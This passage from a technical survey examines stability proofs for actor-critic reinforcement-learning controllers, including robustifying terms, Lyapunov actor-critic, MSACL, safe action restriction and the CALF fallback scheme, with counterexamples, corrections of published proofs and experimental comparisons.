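However, *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin, 2021) identifies an error in the proof. The proof treats the Hamiltonian error of V* as zero for every action, apart from approximation error. For the true V*, it is zero only under the optimal action. In the running example, it equals (u − u*)².

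Suppose the critic stores the single data point x = 1, u = −3, which spans the space of its one weight. The Hamiltonian error there is −2w + 10. Once the real state has converged to zero, only this point still corrects the weight, so w converges to 5 instead of the optimal 4.236, even though the feature x² is exact. The actor then learns u = −5x, which stabilises the system at a cost only 2.3% above the optimum. If the critic replaces the stored action with −5, its weight moves to 4.333, and repeating this replacement amounts to policy iteration. The error is therefore harmless here as long as the controller refreshes its data, but old data that spans the weight space does not guarantee convergence to the optimal weights. Vamvoudakis's earlier proof keeps the corresponding term and bounds it through the actor's error.

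### A term meant to remove the remaining error

The same paper by Vamvoudakis and colleagues claims more than ultimate boundedness. It adds a robustifying term to the actor's output, meant to cancel the effect of all approximation errors and make the state converge to the target itself. In every component of the action, the term is

η = −B‖x‖² / (A + ‖x‖²),

with A positive and B large. For this to work, the paper requires

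B‖x‖² ≥ C(A + ‖x‖²)

at every state in the region, where C is a positive constant made up of bounds on the features, weights and errors.

No finite B satisfies this inequality at x = 0, where the left side is zero and the right side is CA. B could grow as the state approaches the target, but then η would be at most −C arbitrarily close to the target. The controller would push in a fixed direction with strength at least C, so the target would no longer be an equilibrium unless g vanishes there. For example, if dx/dt = u and u = −x − C, the state settles at −C rather than at 0.

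Osinenko and colleagues object instead to how the proof handles the robustifying term, which appears in the derivative of L as ∇V*ᵀgη. It replaces ∇V*ᵀg with a positive upper bound on its size and concludes that the product is always negative. But ∇V*ᵀg can have either sign. Since η always acts in the same direction, it lowers V* on one side of the target and raises it on the other.

Their counterexample is the system

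dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ − ½x₂(1 − g²) + gu,

with stage cost x₂² + u². Its optimal value function is x₁² + x₂², and its optimal policy is u = −gx₂. They assume that the actor has learned this policy perfectly and add the robustifying term with gain K and A = 1. With g = 1 and x₁ = 0, the derivative of the value function is

−2x₂²[1 + Kx₂/(1 + x₂²)].

For K > 2, they state that the derivative is positive for all x₂ from ½(−K − √(K² − 4)) up to zero. The upper end should be ½(−K + √(K² − 4)), not zero, because close to zero the bracket is near 1 and the derivative is negative. For K = 4, the value function rises for x₂ between −3.73 and −0.27.

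The counterexample has two further gaps. First, its state cost is x₂² alone, while the disputed theorem requires a cost that is positive at every state except the target. Second, as the discounted examples illustrated, a rise in V* at some states does not by itself show that the system is unstable. The second gap is easy to close, because with K = 4 the system has additional equilibria at x₂ = 0 and x₁ = −0.27 or −3.73, and a trajectory that starts at one of them never reaches the target.

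A one-variable system avoids both problems. Take dx/dt = u with stage cost x² + u². The optimal value function is x² and the optimal policy is u = −x, which brings every starting state to zero. Adding the robustifying term with A = 1 and B = 4 gives

dx/dt = −x − 4x²/(1 + x²) = −x(x² + 4x + 1)/(1 + x²).

The roots of the quadratic factor, −0.27 and −3.73, are new equilibria. States that start above −0.27 still converge to zero, but those that start below it converge to −3.73. The added term has therefore destroyed global stability, even though the actor is exact, the cost is positive away from the target, and the value function is smooth and grows without limit.

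The original paper also assumes that |g| is below ½. The system dx/dt = 0.4u, with the same cost, satisfies this too. Its optimal policy is still u = −x, so the equilibria are the same and the state only moves more slowly. A gain B below 2 creates no new equilibria, but the theorem requires a large gain, and raising B above 2 leaves fewer negative states that converge to zero. At B = 10 the equilibria are at −0.10 and −9.90, and the only negative states that still converge to zero are those between −0.10 and 0.

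Vamvoudakis and colleagues saw no such failure in their simulations. But in the Van der Pol example, the target is stable without control and the input has no effect when x₁ = 0, so the simulation is a weak test of whether the robustifying term stabilises the system.

Osinenko and colleagues trace the idea to adaptive control, where it works under stronger conditions. For a single state variable, the controller uses learned estimates of f and g to cancel the dynamics and impose dx/dt = −Kx. The designer chooses x²/2 as the state's part of the Lyapunov function, can differentiate it, and always knows which direction of the action lowers it. The update rules for the estimates cancel the error terms exactly, provided the estimate of g stays away from zero.

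In actor-critic learning, the corresponding direction depends on the sign of ∇V*ᵀg, but the critic has not yet learned V*. For the one-variable system, reversing the sign of η when x is negative fixes the controller, because V* is known to increase with distance from zero. With several variables, the designer would have to use the critic's gradient instead, which is reliable only where the critic is already accurate. The designer could also constrain the policy so that the critic's value must decrease, rather than add a correction to the actor's output.

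With a bound on the actor's error ‖u − u*‖, part of the proof would still hold, as in the earlier error budgets. But Osinenko and colleagues point out that no such bound is available beforehand in online learning, because nobody knows how well the chosen network can represent the optimal policy. They also warn that a robustifying term large enough to cover the worst case would interfere with the actor's learning. For systems with random noise, they show that the critic's mean squared error stays bounded under persistent excitation. However, they assume that the fourth moment of the state is bounded, so something else has to stabilise the system first.

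## What did deep actor-critic methods keep of the proof?

Deep reinforcement learning typically uses large neural networks for both actor and critic, has no model that predicts the next state, and picks actions partly at random to explore. Without a model, a learner can test the decrease condition only on transitions it has observed, and no finite set of transitions covers every state.

*Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the condition at every state with a single inequality between averages. Its algorithm, Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC), adds this inequality to soft actor-critic, a widely used deep method that lowers the expected cost while keeping the policy random.

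### The critic as a Lyapunov candidate

LAC's critic L(x, u) takes the state and the action as inputs. A network outputs a vector, and L is the sum of its squared components, so L is never negative. Averaging L(x, u) over the actor's random actions gives L(x), a function of the state alone.

Training fits the critic to one of two targets. One is the discounted value function, r + γL(x', u'), where a slowly updated copy of the network computes the value of the next state. The printed formula takes the maximum over u', which for a cost would describe the worst policy instead of the current one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Vibration Control* (Thorat, 2025) describes LAC with an ordinary next action u' and no discount factor.

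The other target is the sum of stage costs from the current step to N steps later. Han and colleagues take it from model predictive control, which re-plans over a finite horizon at every step. Under a fixed policy, this sum falls in one step by the current cost minus the cost N + 1 steps later. With the halving policy from the running example, a stage cost of x² and N = 5, the cost six steps later is 1/4096 of the current cost, so the sum falls by almost the whole current cost.

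LAC requires that, on average over the stored transitions,

L(x', π(x')) − L(x, u) + α₃r(x, u) ≤ 0,

where α₃ is a positive constant. A second constraint keeps the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, above a floor H. Lagrange multipliers β and λ turn both constraints into penalties, so the actor minimises the average of

β[log π(u|x) + H] + λ[L(x', π(x')) − L(x, u) + α₃r(x, u)].

The multiplier λ rises while the data violate the decrease constraint and falls while they satisfy it, but never below zero.

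### How the constraint changes the actor

In the second bracket, only L(x', π(x')) depends on the actor, because u and r come from stored data. The actor's update therefore lowers the critic's value at the next state, with weight λ. Soft actor-critic also lowers its critic's value, but without a multiplier that can fall to zero. The Lyapunov constraint changes how strongly the actor favours low cost over randomness, but the direction of improvement is the same as in ordinary cost minimisation. Han and colleagues deliberately kept L(x, u) independent of the actor, because otherwise the update could satisfy the constraint by raising the value of the current state.

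The preprint by Han and colleagues reports that λ fell to zero in every training run, and takes this as confirmation that the stability condition holds. An exact critic would not produce this result. All five tasks in the preprint use α₃ = 1. If L is the exact discounted value function of the current policy, then L(x, u) equals r plus γ times the expected L(x', π(x')), and the left side of the constraint averages to

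(1 − γ) · (average of L(x', π(x'))).

This is positive unless all later costs are zero. If L is the exact N-step sum, the left side is the average cost N + 1 steps later, which is also positive. λ would keep growing in both cases. With an exact undiscounted value function, the left side would be zero for any policy of finite cost.

λ can therefore fall only if the critic differs on average from the function it is meant to approximate, so a multiplier of zero is not evidence of stability. Some difference is normal, since many stored transitions come from older policies. A smaller α₃ would let an exact critic meet the constraint. In the halving example with N = 5, any α₃ up to 1 − 1/4096 is small enough.

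### One average in place of every state

Han and colleagues call a system stable in mean cost if the expected stage cost tends to zero from every starting state whose cost is at most some number b. Their theorem guarantees this if a function L lies between α₁r and α₂r at every state, for positive constants α₁ and α₂, and if

average of [L(x') − L(x)] ≤ −α₃ · (average of r).

Here r is the expected cost under the policy, and the averages are taken over the states visited in infinitely long trajectories. The theorem assumes that the state distribution converges to a unique stationary distribution q, meaning that if x has distribution q, so does x'. According to the proof, the long-run sampling distribution equals q.

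It follows that L(x') and L(x) have the same average. As long as this average is finite, which L ≤ α₂r ensures when the average cost is finite, they cancel and the condition becomes

0 ≤ −α₃ · (average of r).

Costs are never negative, so the average cost must be zero. Han and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their assumptions alone. Every L between the two bounds, including L = r, satisfies the condition if the average cost is zero, and no L satisfies it otherwise. The theorem therefore reduces to the claim that a system with zero long-run average cost is stable in mean cost.

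The averaged condition also loses the advantage of Lyapunov's one-step check, because it needs the long-run distribution, which a learner can find only by following trajectories for a very long time. A run that long would show the average cost directly, without a Lyapunov function. The condition also assumes that a limiting distribution exists, which excludes some unstable systems. In the running example with u = 0, the state doubles at every step and has no such distribution.

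Adding noise with variance s² to the halving policy illustrates the cancellation. The long-run average of x² is then 4s²/3. Each step cuts this average to a quarter and the noise adds s², which gives 4s²/3 again. On average, x² falls from states far from zero and rises from states near it, and these changes balance exactly. The averaged condition fails for every L, although the controller keeps the state close to the target.

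LAC's entropy floor creates noise of this kind even if the system has none. The preprint sets the floor at −1 for cart-pole. In the running example, a policy with this entropy needs action noise with a standard deviation of at least about 0.089. The average of x² is then at least 0.0079, so the entropy constraint and the averaged stability condition can't both hold. Switching off the noise after training would remove this conflict, but the constraint was applied to the noisy policy during training.

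The proof also assumes that the probability density of the state stays below a fixed bound at all times. A system that converges to a point violates this assumption, so the assumption excludes the behaviour that the theorem is supposed to establish. For example, if the halving policy starts from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, the density near zero doubles at every step. One could restate the theorem for general distributions, with continuous dynamics and a bounded, continuous cost, but L would still cancel.

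### The robust and optimal-time variants

The same cancellation affects two related methods. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, train a second network to choose harmful disturbances w while the actor learns to resist them. Their theorem requires, for every w up to a given size,

average of [L(x') − L(x)] < average of [η‖w‖ − (α₃ + 1)r],

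where η is a positive constant. With no disturbance, this becomes 0 < −(α₃ + 1) times the average cost, which is impossible. Replacing < with ≤ gives a meaningful statement, that the average cost is at most η/(α₃ + 1) times the average size of the disturbance. But a test of this statement needs only measured costs and disturbances.

*A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) aims to correct a different weakness. LAC's condition does not distinguish a policy that converges quickly from one that converges slowly, and once λ reaches zero the actor has no incentive to improve. The paper's algorithm, adaptive Lyapunov actor-critic (ALAC), requires

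average of [L(x') − L(x)] ≤ −k · (average of [L(x) − mL(x')]).

After cancellation, with k positive and m below 1, this means that the average of L is zero. During training, ALAC sets k = 1 − λ and m to the smaller of λ and γ, so the constraint tightens as λ falls. At λ = 0 it becomes L(x') ≤ 0 on average, which only a system with no remaining cost can satisfy. Tightening the constraint therefore restores the incentive to minimise cost.

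### What the experiments measured

The cancellation removes the stability proof, but LAC can still be a good learning algorithm. Han and colleagues trained it from ten random initialisations on each of several simulated tasks, and it converged on every task. Soft actor-critic reached similar costs on cart-pole, a running robot, a robot arm and a swimmer, but did worse on a four-legged robot and on two gene networks in which a protein concentration has to follow a reference. From 20 initial states in each gene network, every LAC trajectory converged to the reference, while soft actor-critic's trajectories diverged or oscillated.

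In disturbance tests, the cart-pole was pushed with forces of 80 to 150, while its controller could apply at most 20. Over 100 trials at each force, the pole fell less often under LAC than under soft actor-critic or a linear-quadratic controller computed from the model. Han and colleagues had removed the soft actor-critic policies that did not converge before these tests, so training failures don't explain the gap.

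They also compared sums over 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps with the full value function. All learned cart-pole at similar cost, but resistance to pushes decreased as the horizon grew, so the value function was a less robust Lyapunov candidate than the finite sums in this test. The preprint's settings use the value function only for the running robot and five-step sums for the other four tasks.

The optimal-time paper's independent comparison is less favourable to LAC. The following costs are averages over five training seeds, and lower is better.

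| Task | Soft actor-critic | LAC | LAC, larger α₃ | ALAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 22.7 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 26.2 |
| Running robot | 16.6 | 119.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 155.2 | 166.9 | 125.6 | 101.0 |
| Minitaur (four-legged) | 692.2 | 612.2 | 666.6 | 493.0 |
| Space robot, reaching | 8.9 | 35.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Across the ten tasks, LAC had a higher cost than soft actor-critic on six, LAC with a larger α₃ did on three, and ALAC did only on cart-pole. The effect of α₃ is consistent with the actor's update, since a larger α₃ makes the constraint harder to satisfy, so λ stays positive for longer and the actor keeps lowering the cost. These gains can come from a better balance between cost and randomness, without any Lyapunov guarantee.

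On cart-pole, the robust variant's policies recovered from pushes four to six times the largest control force, while the other methods, including two controllers that had the full model, almost always failed. The robust variant was also the least likely to drop the pole when the pole's length and the cart's mass differed from training.

### A bound for finite data

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, concede that the earlier results relied on infinite data. They propose a test that uses M trajectories of T steps each. They cap the stage cost at a number C and assume that the total distance between the state's distribution and the stationary one, summed over T steps, is at most 2Tᵛ for some v between 0 and 1. Their theorem has two main conditions:

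- T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1 − v)), where b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)C,
- the sampled average of L(x') − L(x) + α₃r(x) is at most −ε, for some positive ε.

If both hold, the theorem states that the system is mean square stable, meaning that the expected squared distance from the target goes to zero, with probability at least

1 − exp(−2M[(ε − 2b₁Tᵛ⁻¹)/b₂]²), where b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)C.

On finite trajectories, L does not cancel completely. The intermediate values do, and the average along one trajectory becomes

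[L(end) − L(start)]/T + α₃ · (mean cost).

L lies between 0 and α₂C, and costs are not negative, so this expression is never below −α₂C/T. The second condition therefore requires ε ≤ α₂C/T. But the first condition, rearranged, requires

ε ≥ (α₂ + α₃)C · Tᵛ/T.

Since Tᵛ is at least 1, this lower limit is always above the upper limit, α₂C/T. The two conditions can't hold together for any system, any L or any amount of data, so the theorem never applies. The published plot shows confidence rising sharply once T passes its minimum, but the largest attainable ε shrinks as T grows.

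The published settings are C = 1000, α₃ = 0.005, ε = 0.0001 and T = 250. The network for L includes a term of 0.01 times the cost, so α₂ is at least 0.01 and b₁ is at least 15. The first condition then requires more than 150,000 steps per trajectory, over 600 times as many as the experiment used. With α₂ = 0.01, trajectories of 150,000 steps would already limit ε to 0.000067, below the 0.0001 used.

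The confidence formula has a separate error. It is valid only if ε exceeds 2b₁Tᵛ⁻¹, but the first condition guarantees only that ε exceeds half that value. When ε falls between the two values, the difference in the formula is negative, and squaring it hides the negative sign. The formula also assumes that L and the policy are fixed before sampling, but the algorithm keeps adjusting both until the test passes, so a valid test would need new trajectories.

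The distance assumption is also too strong for many stable systems. Suppose the halving policy starts from a uniform distribution. The state gets arbitrarily close to zero but almost never equals it. The limit is a point mass at zero, so the theorem's distance between the state's distribution and the limit stays at its maximum of 2. These distances sum to 2T over T steps, which exceeds 2Tᵛ for every T above 1.

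Without the theorem, a negative sampled average shows only that L fell by more than α₃ times the total stage cost over the observed trajectories. The faulty motor from the first section, x' = 0.5x + 0.1, never brings the state to zero. Yet starting from x = 1, with L and the stage cost both x² and α₃ = 0.1, the average stays negative for any trajectory of up to 202 steps. It takes longer than that for the permanent error to add enough cost to outweigh the large initial drop in L.

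### L-REINFORCE on cart-pole

The 2026 paper's learning algorithm, L-REINFORCE, does not depend on the failed bound. It builds on REINFORCE, a classical method that makes each action less likely in proportion to the costs that follow it. L-REINFORCE adds the value of L at the end of the trajectory to those costs. L's starting value doesn't affect the update because the policy doesn't influence that value. In effect, the Lyapunov condition gives REINFORCE a learned terminal cost that accounts for what happens after the trajectory ends.

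Han and colleagues tested L-REINFORCE on a simulated cart-pole with three possible forces, −10, 0 and 10. Each update used 20 trajectories of 250 steps. In the published trajectories, L-REINFORCE balances the pole and brings the cart to the centre from several starting positions. With REINFORCE, the cart does not settle and the pole oscillates. The experiment supports the terminal cost as an improvement on REINFORCE, the only baseline, but does not compare it with stronger methods.

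The trained policy does not have the property named in the theorem, because it assigns a positive probability to each of the three forces at every state. It sometimes pushes the cart even when the pole is upright and at rest, so the expected squared distance from the target can't go to zero. The simulation can show only that the state stays close to the target.

### Learning from several steps

Recent work still uses Lyapunov conditions as training signals. *LC-SAC* (2026), for example, adds a Lyapunov criterion to the policy loss of soft actor-critic. The paper also lists limits on the guarantees of such methods, including their reliance on approximate value functions and sometimes approximate certificates. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (Osinenko, 2026) instead enforces the critic's decrease directly while the system runs.

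Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, separate the two roles that LAC combines. Their method keeps soft actor-critic's ordinary critic for the reward and trains another network, V, as the Lyapunov function. V therefore no longer has to approximate future cost. The training loss pushes V to lie between ‖x‖² and 2‖x‖² and to shrink by 15% per step, so that after k steps

V(x after k steps) ≤ 0.85ᵏ V(x).

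The method stores sequences of n consecutive steps and labels each later state by whether it is close enough to the target. A state k steps after the start is close enough if its distance from the target is at most √2 · 0.85^(k/2) times the starting distance. The distance can therefore grow by about 30% after one step but must be below its starting value after five. The loss penalises V for violating the inequality at states within the limit and for satisfying it at states beyond the limit, so that V does not indicate progress where the trajectory made none. Shorter intervals get more weight, and a correction factor reduces the influence of actions that the current policy would be unlikely to take.

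The actor maximises its usual objective plus a bonus for decreases in V beyond the required rate. The bonus covers several steps, which gives the actor information about slower trends. But it is only one term in the objective, so the actor can still learn a policy that increases V if the reward is high enough.

Zhang and colleagues trained each method five times on six simulated tasks, then tested the best of the five policies from 100 initial states. The table gives the percentage of trajectories that came within 0.01 of the target. POLYC, one of the baselines, adds a learned Lyapunov function to another standard policy-learning method.

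| Task | MSACL | Soft actor-critic | LAC | POLYC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pendulum | 98 | 74 | 78 | 69 |
| Ducted fan | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Two-link arm | 100 | 67 | 100 | 60 |
| Car following a path | 99 | 85 | 17 | 90 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quadrotor result is the strongest, since every other method failed there at this precision. However, a quadrotor can enter the radius without converging. MSACL's quadrotor first came within 0.01 after about 50 steps on average, but spent only 620 of the roughly 950 remaining steps within that distance. LAC's quadrotor always came within 0.2, but took 472 steps to get there and then stayed for only 21.

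The comparison with LAC is not entirely even, because the other methods received an extra reward for being very close to the target, while LAC's cost was a plain quadratic in the state. Picking the best of five training runs also leaves out how often training fails. Unlike LAC, soft actor-critic received the extra reward, so its results are a better baseline for the effect of the Lyapunov network.

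Tests with different sequence lengths support longer sequences, though not uniformly. On the two-link arm, lengths of 5, 10 and 15 gave success rates of 64% to 71%, about the same as soft actor-critic, and a length of 20 gave 100%. On the ducted fan, a length of 10 gave 100% but a length of 20 gave only 95%. The shortest setting, n = 1, does not test a one-step condition because it leaves the Lyapunov sums in the published formulas empty. Testing that condition would require n = 2, which is not among the reported settings.

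Zhang and colleagues state that MSACL has no formal stability guarantee, and propose combining it with tools that verify a function after training. Their exponential stability theorem is a standard result that assumes the bounds on V and its decrease at every step. Training reduces violations of these conditions on sampled sequences, but does not establish that they hold everywhere.

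## Can the policy be restricted to actions that lower the critic?

Lyapunov actor-critic penalises increases in its critic only on average, so single actions can still raise it. A hard rule removes those actions before the agent can choose them. In the running example, x² falls exactly when 2x + u is closer to zero than x is, which for positive x means that u lies between −3x and −x. An agent restricted to actions between −2.9x and −1.1x shrinks the state by at least 10% per step, even if it picks among them at random. The rule would also exclude u = −0.618x, the policy that is optimal for γ = 0.2 but makes the state grow.

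To restrict the policy to actions that lower a function, a method needs that function and a way to predict which actions will lower it. In early methods the designer supplied the function, while later methods try to use the critic.

### A hand-designed function

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee safety by restricting the actions the agent may choose, regardless of how it learns. Let T be a target region and L a function that is positive outside it. Suppose that from every state outside T, every permitted action either enters T or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ > 0. A system starting at state x outside T then enters T within L(x)/Δ steps, rounded up, because L would otherwise fall to zero or below while the system was still outside T.

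A fixed drop is a stronger requirement than the usual decrease condition. Under the halving policy, x² falls by less and less near zero, so T has to be a region around the target. If T contains the states within 0.1 of zero, Δ can be 0.03, and the theorem guarantees arrival from x = 1 within 34 steps, although the policy actually takes 4.

A second theorem covers random dynamics and agents that lower L only some of the time. If L is bounded and, at every step, drops by Δ with at least some fixed positive probability, the system reaches T with probability 1. This holds because a long enough run of consecutive drops must eventually occur.

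The main test was a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it must swing back and forth to gain energy. At rest, the pendulum has energy 0 when hanging and 2 when upright, in the paper's units. From any state with energy 2, it swings up to the top without torque. Perkins and Barto therefore used L = 2 − energy. The motor adds energy at a rate equal to torque times angular velocity, so pushing in the direction of motion lowers L. They designed two controllers that do this, one with full torque and one with half, and adjusted both to avoid stalling where the torque balances gravity.

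Once per second, the agent chose which controller to run. The table compares agents that had different sets of controllers to choose from, over 25 training runs of 20,000 trials each. A trial timed out after 900 steps.

| Controllers available | Success in first 10 test trials | Mean time in last 1,000 test trials | Longest test trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two energy-raising controllers | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
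| Those two and constant torque either way | 96.0% | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant torque either way | 82.4% | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant torque and a linear controller for the top | 50.4% | 18.7 s | timed out |

The first agent never failed, and it was faster than the full-torque controller alone, which takes 24.8 seconds. But it ended up slower than the other agents. The pendulum hardly moves near each turning point, so it gains little energy there. A faster strategy is to brake hard and turn the pendulum round quickly, but this briefly lowers the energy, which the rule forbids.

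The second agent shows that good controllers are not enough if the agent can ignore them. It succeeded in all of its first ten learning trials, when it chose a controller at random 10% of the time, which ensured that it occasionally picked one that raised the energy. In test trials, without this randomness, it sometimes got stuck.

Results on a simulated robot arm with three joints showed the same pattern with larger differences. Here L was a quadratic function from a linear-quadratic design, and whenever the agent's chosen controller would not lower L fast enough, one known to do so replaced it. The mean test cost at the start of learning was 445 with this rule and 2,219 without it. By the end it was 320 with the rule and 284 without. The worst test trial had a cost of 2,412 with the rule and 244,510 without, although the unrestricted agent could also have chosen the reliable controller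 at any time.

The designer knew the dynamics in all these experiments, so Perkins and Barto concede that the agent could learn in simulation, where failures do no harm. For uncertain dynamics, they conjecture that a single function that works for a whole class of systems could play the same role.

### Constraints inside the actor-critic optimisation

Göhrt and colleagues put the rule into online ADP in continuous time. They assume a known Lyapunov function V and a known controller under which V falls at a rate of at least k(x), where k is positive away from the target. The actor minimises the stage cost plus the rate of change of the critic, subject to

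dV/dt ≤ −k(x) + s,

where s is a small tolerance. A barrier term that grows without limit near the boundary of this constraint keeps the action inside it. Unlike the robustifying term of Vamvoudakis and colleagues, which always pushes in one direction, the constraint uses the gradient of a known function.

V decreases wherever k(x) > s, so the state converges to the set where k(x) ≤ s. In the published example, this set is a disc of radius 0.32. The proof does not use the critic, so a badly wrong critic would raise the cost but would not destabilise the system.

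The example system is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ − x₂², dx₂/dt = x₁x₂ + u,

with stage cost x₁² + x₂² + u²/4 and V = ½(x₁² + x₂²). Göhrt and colleagues report lower costs than under the known controller, u = −x₁ − x₂, for a range of the 2,601 starting states they tried. But substituting V into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation leaves

min over u of [ x₂² + u²/4 + x₂u ] = 0,

which holds with u = −2x₂. The supplied Lyapunov function is therefore the optimal value function itself, and the optimal policy satisfies the constraint everywhere. The example can't show how much performance the rule costs with a less fortunate choice of V.

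Osinenko, Beckenbach and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee*, require the critic itself to fall. At each sampling time, their method chooses the action and the critic's weights together, under four constraints:

- the new weights must not raise the critic's value at the current state;
- at the predicted next state, the critic must be at least V, a known control Lyapunov function;
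- the critic must fall by a set amount between the current state and the predicted next state;
- the critic must stay between two increasing functions of the distance from the target.

The first three allow small tolerances. Weight changes can't raise the critic and each action lowers it, so its value falls from sample to sample even while its weights are being updated. The comparison with V ensures that the optimisation always has a solution. The method assumes that some choice of weights makes the critic equal to V. With those weights, a known stabilising action lowers the critic, and switching to them doesn't raise it because the previous critic was at least V. The method gives practical stability if the sampling interval is short enough.

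The paper also assumes that the critic is positive away from the target for every choice of weights. No weighted sum of features can satisfy this, because reversing the sign of all the weights reverses the sign of the critic. The designer would have to restrict the weights to those that make the critic positive.

The test system was the continuous-time version of the three-variable system that Benahmed and colleagues analysed. Over most of a grid of starting states, the method's cost was 20–40% lower than the nominal controller's. In the published trajectory, it used less control effort but converged more slowly.

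### CALF: a test at every step

Both ADP schemes need a Lyapunov function and a model that predicts the effect of an action. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) needs neither. It requires only a fallback policy that already brings the system to the target. The critic Q(x, u) estimates the total cost of taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards. The agent stores the weights, state and action from the last time the critic passed a test, and Q† denotes the critic's value computed from them. Each step then works as follows.

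1. The agent observes the new state x and finds the action u that minimises the stored critic.
2. It searches for new weights that fit the recent costs as well as possible, subject to

   Q(x, u) ≤ Q† − ν and C₁‖x‖² ≤ Q(x, u) ≤ C₂‖x‖²,

   where ν, C₁ and C₂ are positive constants.
3. If it finds such weights, it stores them with the new state and action, and applies the learned action.
4. If it finds none, it keeps the old weights and applies the fallback action. The next test again compares the critic with Q†.

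The convergence proof bounds the number of passes. Q† is never negative and falls by at least ν at each pass, so the number of passes is at most the initial Q† divided by ν. After the last pass, the fallback acts alone and takes the system to the target from wherever it is. Switching between two stabilising policies can be unstable in general, but a finite number of switches doesn't prevent convergence.

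The test is weaker than the decrease condition, because the critic can pass if its weights change while the state moves away from the origin. In the running example with C₁ = 0.1 and C₂ = 1000, suppose the critic's value along the trajectory is wx², starting at x = 1 with w = 100, and the learned action is always u = 0, which doubles the state. At x = 2 the critic passes if w drops to just under 25, and with further drops in w it can pass again at 4, 8 and 16. It fails at x = 32, because the lower bound is 102.4 and Q† is just under 100.

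The halving fallback then returns the state to 16, the critic passes, and the state doubles again. With ν = 10⁻⁶, this cycle could repeat about 74 million times before Q† fell too low for the critic to pass at 16. The requirement to fit observed costs makes such a run unlikely, but the theorem does not rule it out.

Osinenko and colleagues also call the stored critic a multi-step Lyapunov function, meaning one that falls at least once in every fixed number of steps. Their proof contradicts this, since Q† stays constant after the last pass. The proof does establish that the system converges for any critic the algorithm might learn.

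### The mobile-robot comparison

*A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues, 2024) extends CALF to random dynamics and applies it to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot has to drive from (−1, −1) to the origin. A circular patch of radius 0.1, halfway along the direct route, limits its speed to 0.01 metres per second. The fallback is a classical controller that doesn't account for the patch.

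They trained each learning method from 20 random seeds, for at least 40 episodes of 500 steps each.

| Method | Episodes in which the robot reached the target |
|---|---|
| CALF | 100% |
| SARSA-m | about 50% |
| Proximal policy optimisation | at most 30% |

Proximal policy optimisation is a widely used deep method, and 40 episodes are few for it. SARSA-m is the more useful comparison. It is a modified version of SARSA, a classical method that learns the value of the actions it takes, and Yaremenko and colleagues obtained it from CALF by removing the fallback. Its lower success rate is direct evidence that the fallback matters within an episode. (In the earlier simulation study by Osinenko and colleagues, ordinary SARSA never reached the target at all.)

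CALF also had a lower cost than the fallback alone, and its cost was close to that of a model predictive controller that knew the robot's equations. The learned part therefore contributed a route around the slow patch, which the fallback could not provide. The physical robot only repeated each method's best episodes, so those runs do not measure reliability.

The theorem does not explain the 100% success rate. With the published settings, ν = 10⁻⁶, C₁ = 0.1 and C₂ = 1000, the initial critic value lies between 0.2 and 2,000, so the proof allows at least 200,000 passes. An episode has only 500 steps, so the learned policy could have acted at every step without violating any condition of the theorem. The bounds on Q also allow the state at a pass to be up to 100 times as far from the target as it was at the start.

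According to the listed settings, the critic is linear in the robot's position and heading, so it is negative on one side of the target and can't be a Lyapunov function there. CALF's proof still holds because CALF checks the critic only at the states it visits and the proof relies on the fallback for convergence.

### How much of the guarantee comes from the fallback?

In the long run, the guarantee comes entirely from the fallback. The proof in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025) shows this explicitly for a simpler version of CALF, in which only the fallback acts after some finite time. A 2026 paper with the same title, by Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, develops this version further and measures how often the fallback acts.

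Their wrapper uses a trained policy and critic without changing either. It applies the learned action if the critic's estimate of future cost is at least ν below its lowest earlier value. Otherwise, it applies the learned action with a probability that shrinks over time, and the fallback action the rest of the time. Inside the target region, it always applies the fallback action. If the critic's estimates are bounded and the random acceptance probabilities have a finite sum, the wrapper applies the learned action only finitely many times.

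In the following results, a pendulum has to reach the upright position within 200 steps. Malaniya and colleagues tested a weak policy from early in training and a strong one from later, with 100 trials for each entry. The settings range from no random acceptance to very frequent random acceptance.

| Random acceptance | Weak: fallback actions | Weak: success | Strong: fallback actions | Strong: success | Strong: cost |
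|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 373 |
| None | 99.5% | 100% | 88.3% | 100% | 215 |
| Low | 90.4% | 100% | 84.7% | 100% | 203 |
| Medium | 55.5% | 72% | 73.5% | 100% | 220 |
| High | 32.3% | 12% | 66.7% | 92% | 274 |
| Very high | 6.7% | 2% | 59.6% | 84% | 306 |
| Learned policy only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% | 341 |

The theorem covers every row except the last, including the one with a 2% success rate. It guarantees only eventual arrival. The highest setting allows an average of about 1,900 randomly accepted actions, nearly ten times the length of an episode, before the fallback takes over permanently. For a task with a deadline, the share of fallback actions is therefore more informative than the theorem.

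Letting the strong learned policy supply about 15% of the actions nearly halved the cost, and no trial failed. Across four tasks, the wrapper had a significantly lower cost than the fallback in 23 of 24 comparisons with strong policies. With weak policies, its cost was significantly lower in only one comparison and significantly higher in 15. In an underwater navigation task, a weak policy that supplied 11% of the actions raised the cost from 660 to 1,148, although the vehicle still always arrived. The fallback protects convergence, but whether the wrapper is worth using depends on the quality of the learned policy and its critic.

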